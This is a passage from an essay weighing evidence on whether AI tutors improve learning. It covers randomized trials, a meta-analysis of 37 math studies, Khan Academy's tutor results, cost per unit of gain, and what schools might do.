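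Yet Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found nearly the opposite with 7,200 students. They randomly assigned classes to start using AI immediately or a term later, and let each instructor decide what to build. Some made coaches that question students, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, though the smaller estimate could be as low as 0.02. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one researcher who found hints of gains for struggling middle school pupils from one tool and lower grades for college students from another.

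With AI, the worst outcome is that pupils learn less than they would have without it, and this can happen because they use it so much. People who forecast from film and television would have missed this danger. They would have expected wasted money at worst, because a projector that nobody uses does no harm.

### The average of 37 studies

Strohmaier and three colleagues keep a running summary of the research on AI and math, which they update every two months. In the November 2026 version, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, combine 37 studies with 6,061 participants and estimate an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations. The figure was 0.57 in the previous version. The gain depends heavily on what teachers do:

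| How pupils used AI | Studies | Estimated gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside a teacher's instruction | 27 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| With no teacher in either group | 8 | 0.21 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| In place of a teacher | 4 | 0.09 | −0.35 to 0.52 |

This is the best evidence for Meyer's view that people matter, although the last row rests on only four studies.

The average effect of 0.52 is far above anything in Tennessee, and a school should not expect it. The studies had about 160 participants each on average, and in all but three of the 74 comparisons the researchers tested pupils immediately afterward. About one program in nine would probably do harm if true effects vary around 0.52 with the standard deviation of 0.42 that Strohmaier and colleagues estimate. They found no sign that journals had left out failures, but small, short studies of keen classes can overstate a product's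 effect even when the research is honest.

Good studies of AI in ordinary American schools are recent. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies tested AI with pupils in American schools. The earlier review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), had found no such studies.

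### Two forecasts, not one

The prediction that AI tutors will not transform schools has held up so far. Khan predicted a transformation in 2023, and three years later Khan Academy's leaders admitted that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most pupils. Pupils mostly didn't use the tutor, and stronger pupils got more out of it, as the precedents had suggested.

The prediction that AI tutors will not help pupils has done badly. Anyone using practice software as the reference class would have forecast a gain of 0.05 to 0.20, and the Tennessee result falls inside that range. The Sierra Leone figure is larger but still compatible with the range, given the margin of error. The history of school technology was a good guide when people used its measured effects rather than its broken promises.

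The two forecasts differ because the causes differ. Reich's first cause, that teachers fit new tools to what they already do, is a strong reason to expect schools to look much the same in ten years, but it is no reason to expect no gains in learning. In the trial at 19 universities, instructors fitted AI to their own courses, one of them with the express aim of "keeping the structure of the course the same," and exam scores rose. Teachers' habit of fitting tools to existing practice may make modest improvement possible even as it prevents radical change.

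The five failures also support the first forecast less than they seem to. Film, radio, television, computers and online courses all ran into the same habits among teachers and the same reluctance among pupils, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. That evidence is still relevant because AI tutors are entering the same schools.

Defenders of AI tutors can ask for more time, as defenders of electric motors could in 1900, and they have a better case than most. They can name what schools have yet to change, how lessons are built around the tool, and point to classes in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities that changed this and did better. They can't yet show that such gains last, since the Sierra Leone trial ran for eight weeks and few of the university classes went through a second round. The trial in which grades fell is also a warning that building a tutor into a course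 isn't enough by itself.

AI may also change schools through uses other than tutoring. Reich thinks pupils use it mainly to do their homework, and he suspects that teachers are responding by moving writing assignments into class. If take-home essays disappear, AI will have changed schooling more than film ever did, in a way nobody promised.

### What a school should do with this

An AI tutor with disappointing results can still be worth buying. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year. For a gain of 0.07 standard deviations, that is around $2 per hundredth of a standard deviation, compared with $100 for human tutoring that costs $3,000 and produces a gain of 0.3. The program doesn't replace human tutoring, because buying a pupil five licenses wouldn't produce five times the gain. But Edison's mistaken predictions about film give a district that already staffs remedial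 sessions little reason to reject the program.

The precedents and the trials are a reason to put the tutor into lessons that a teacher runs, to expect little from handing out logins alone, and to keep general chatbots away from practice that pupils need to do themselves. To measure the results, Reich suggests that teachers compare, say, lab reports from 2022 with reports that pupils write with feedback from AI. This is quick and cheap, but it could mislead because, as in the Turkish trial, work done with AI can improve while the pupil learns less. It would be safer to have pupils write the new reports in class without AI.
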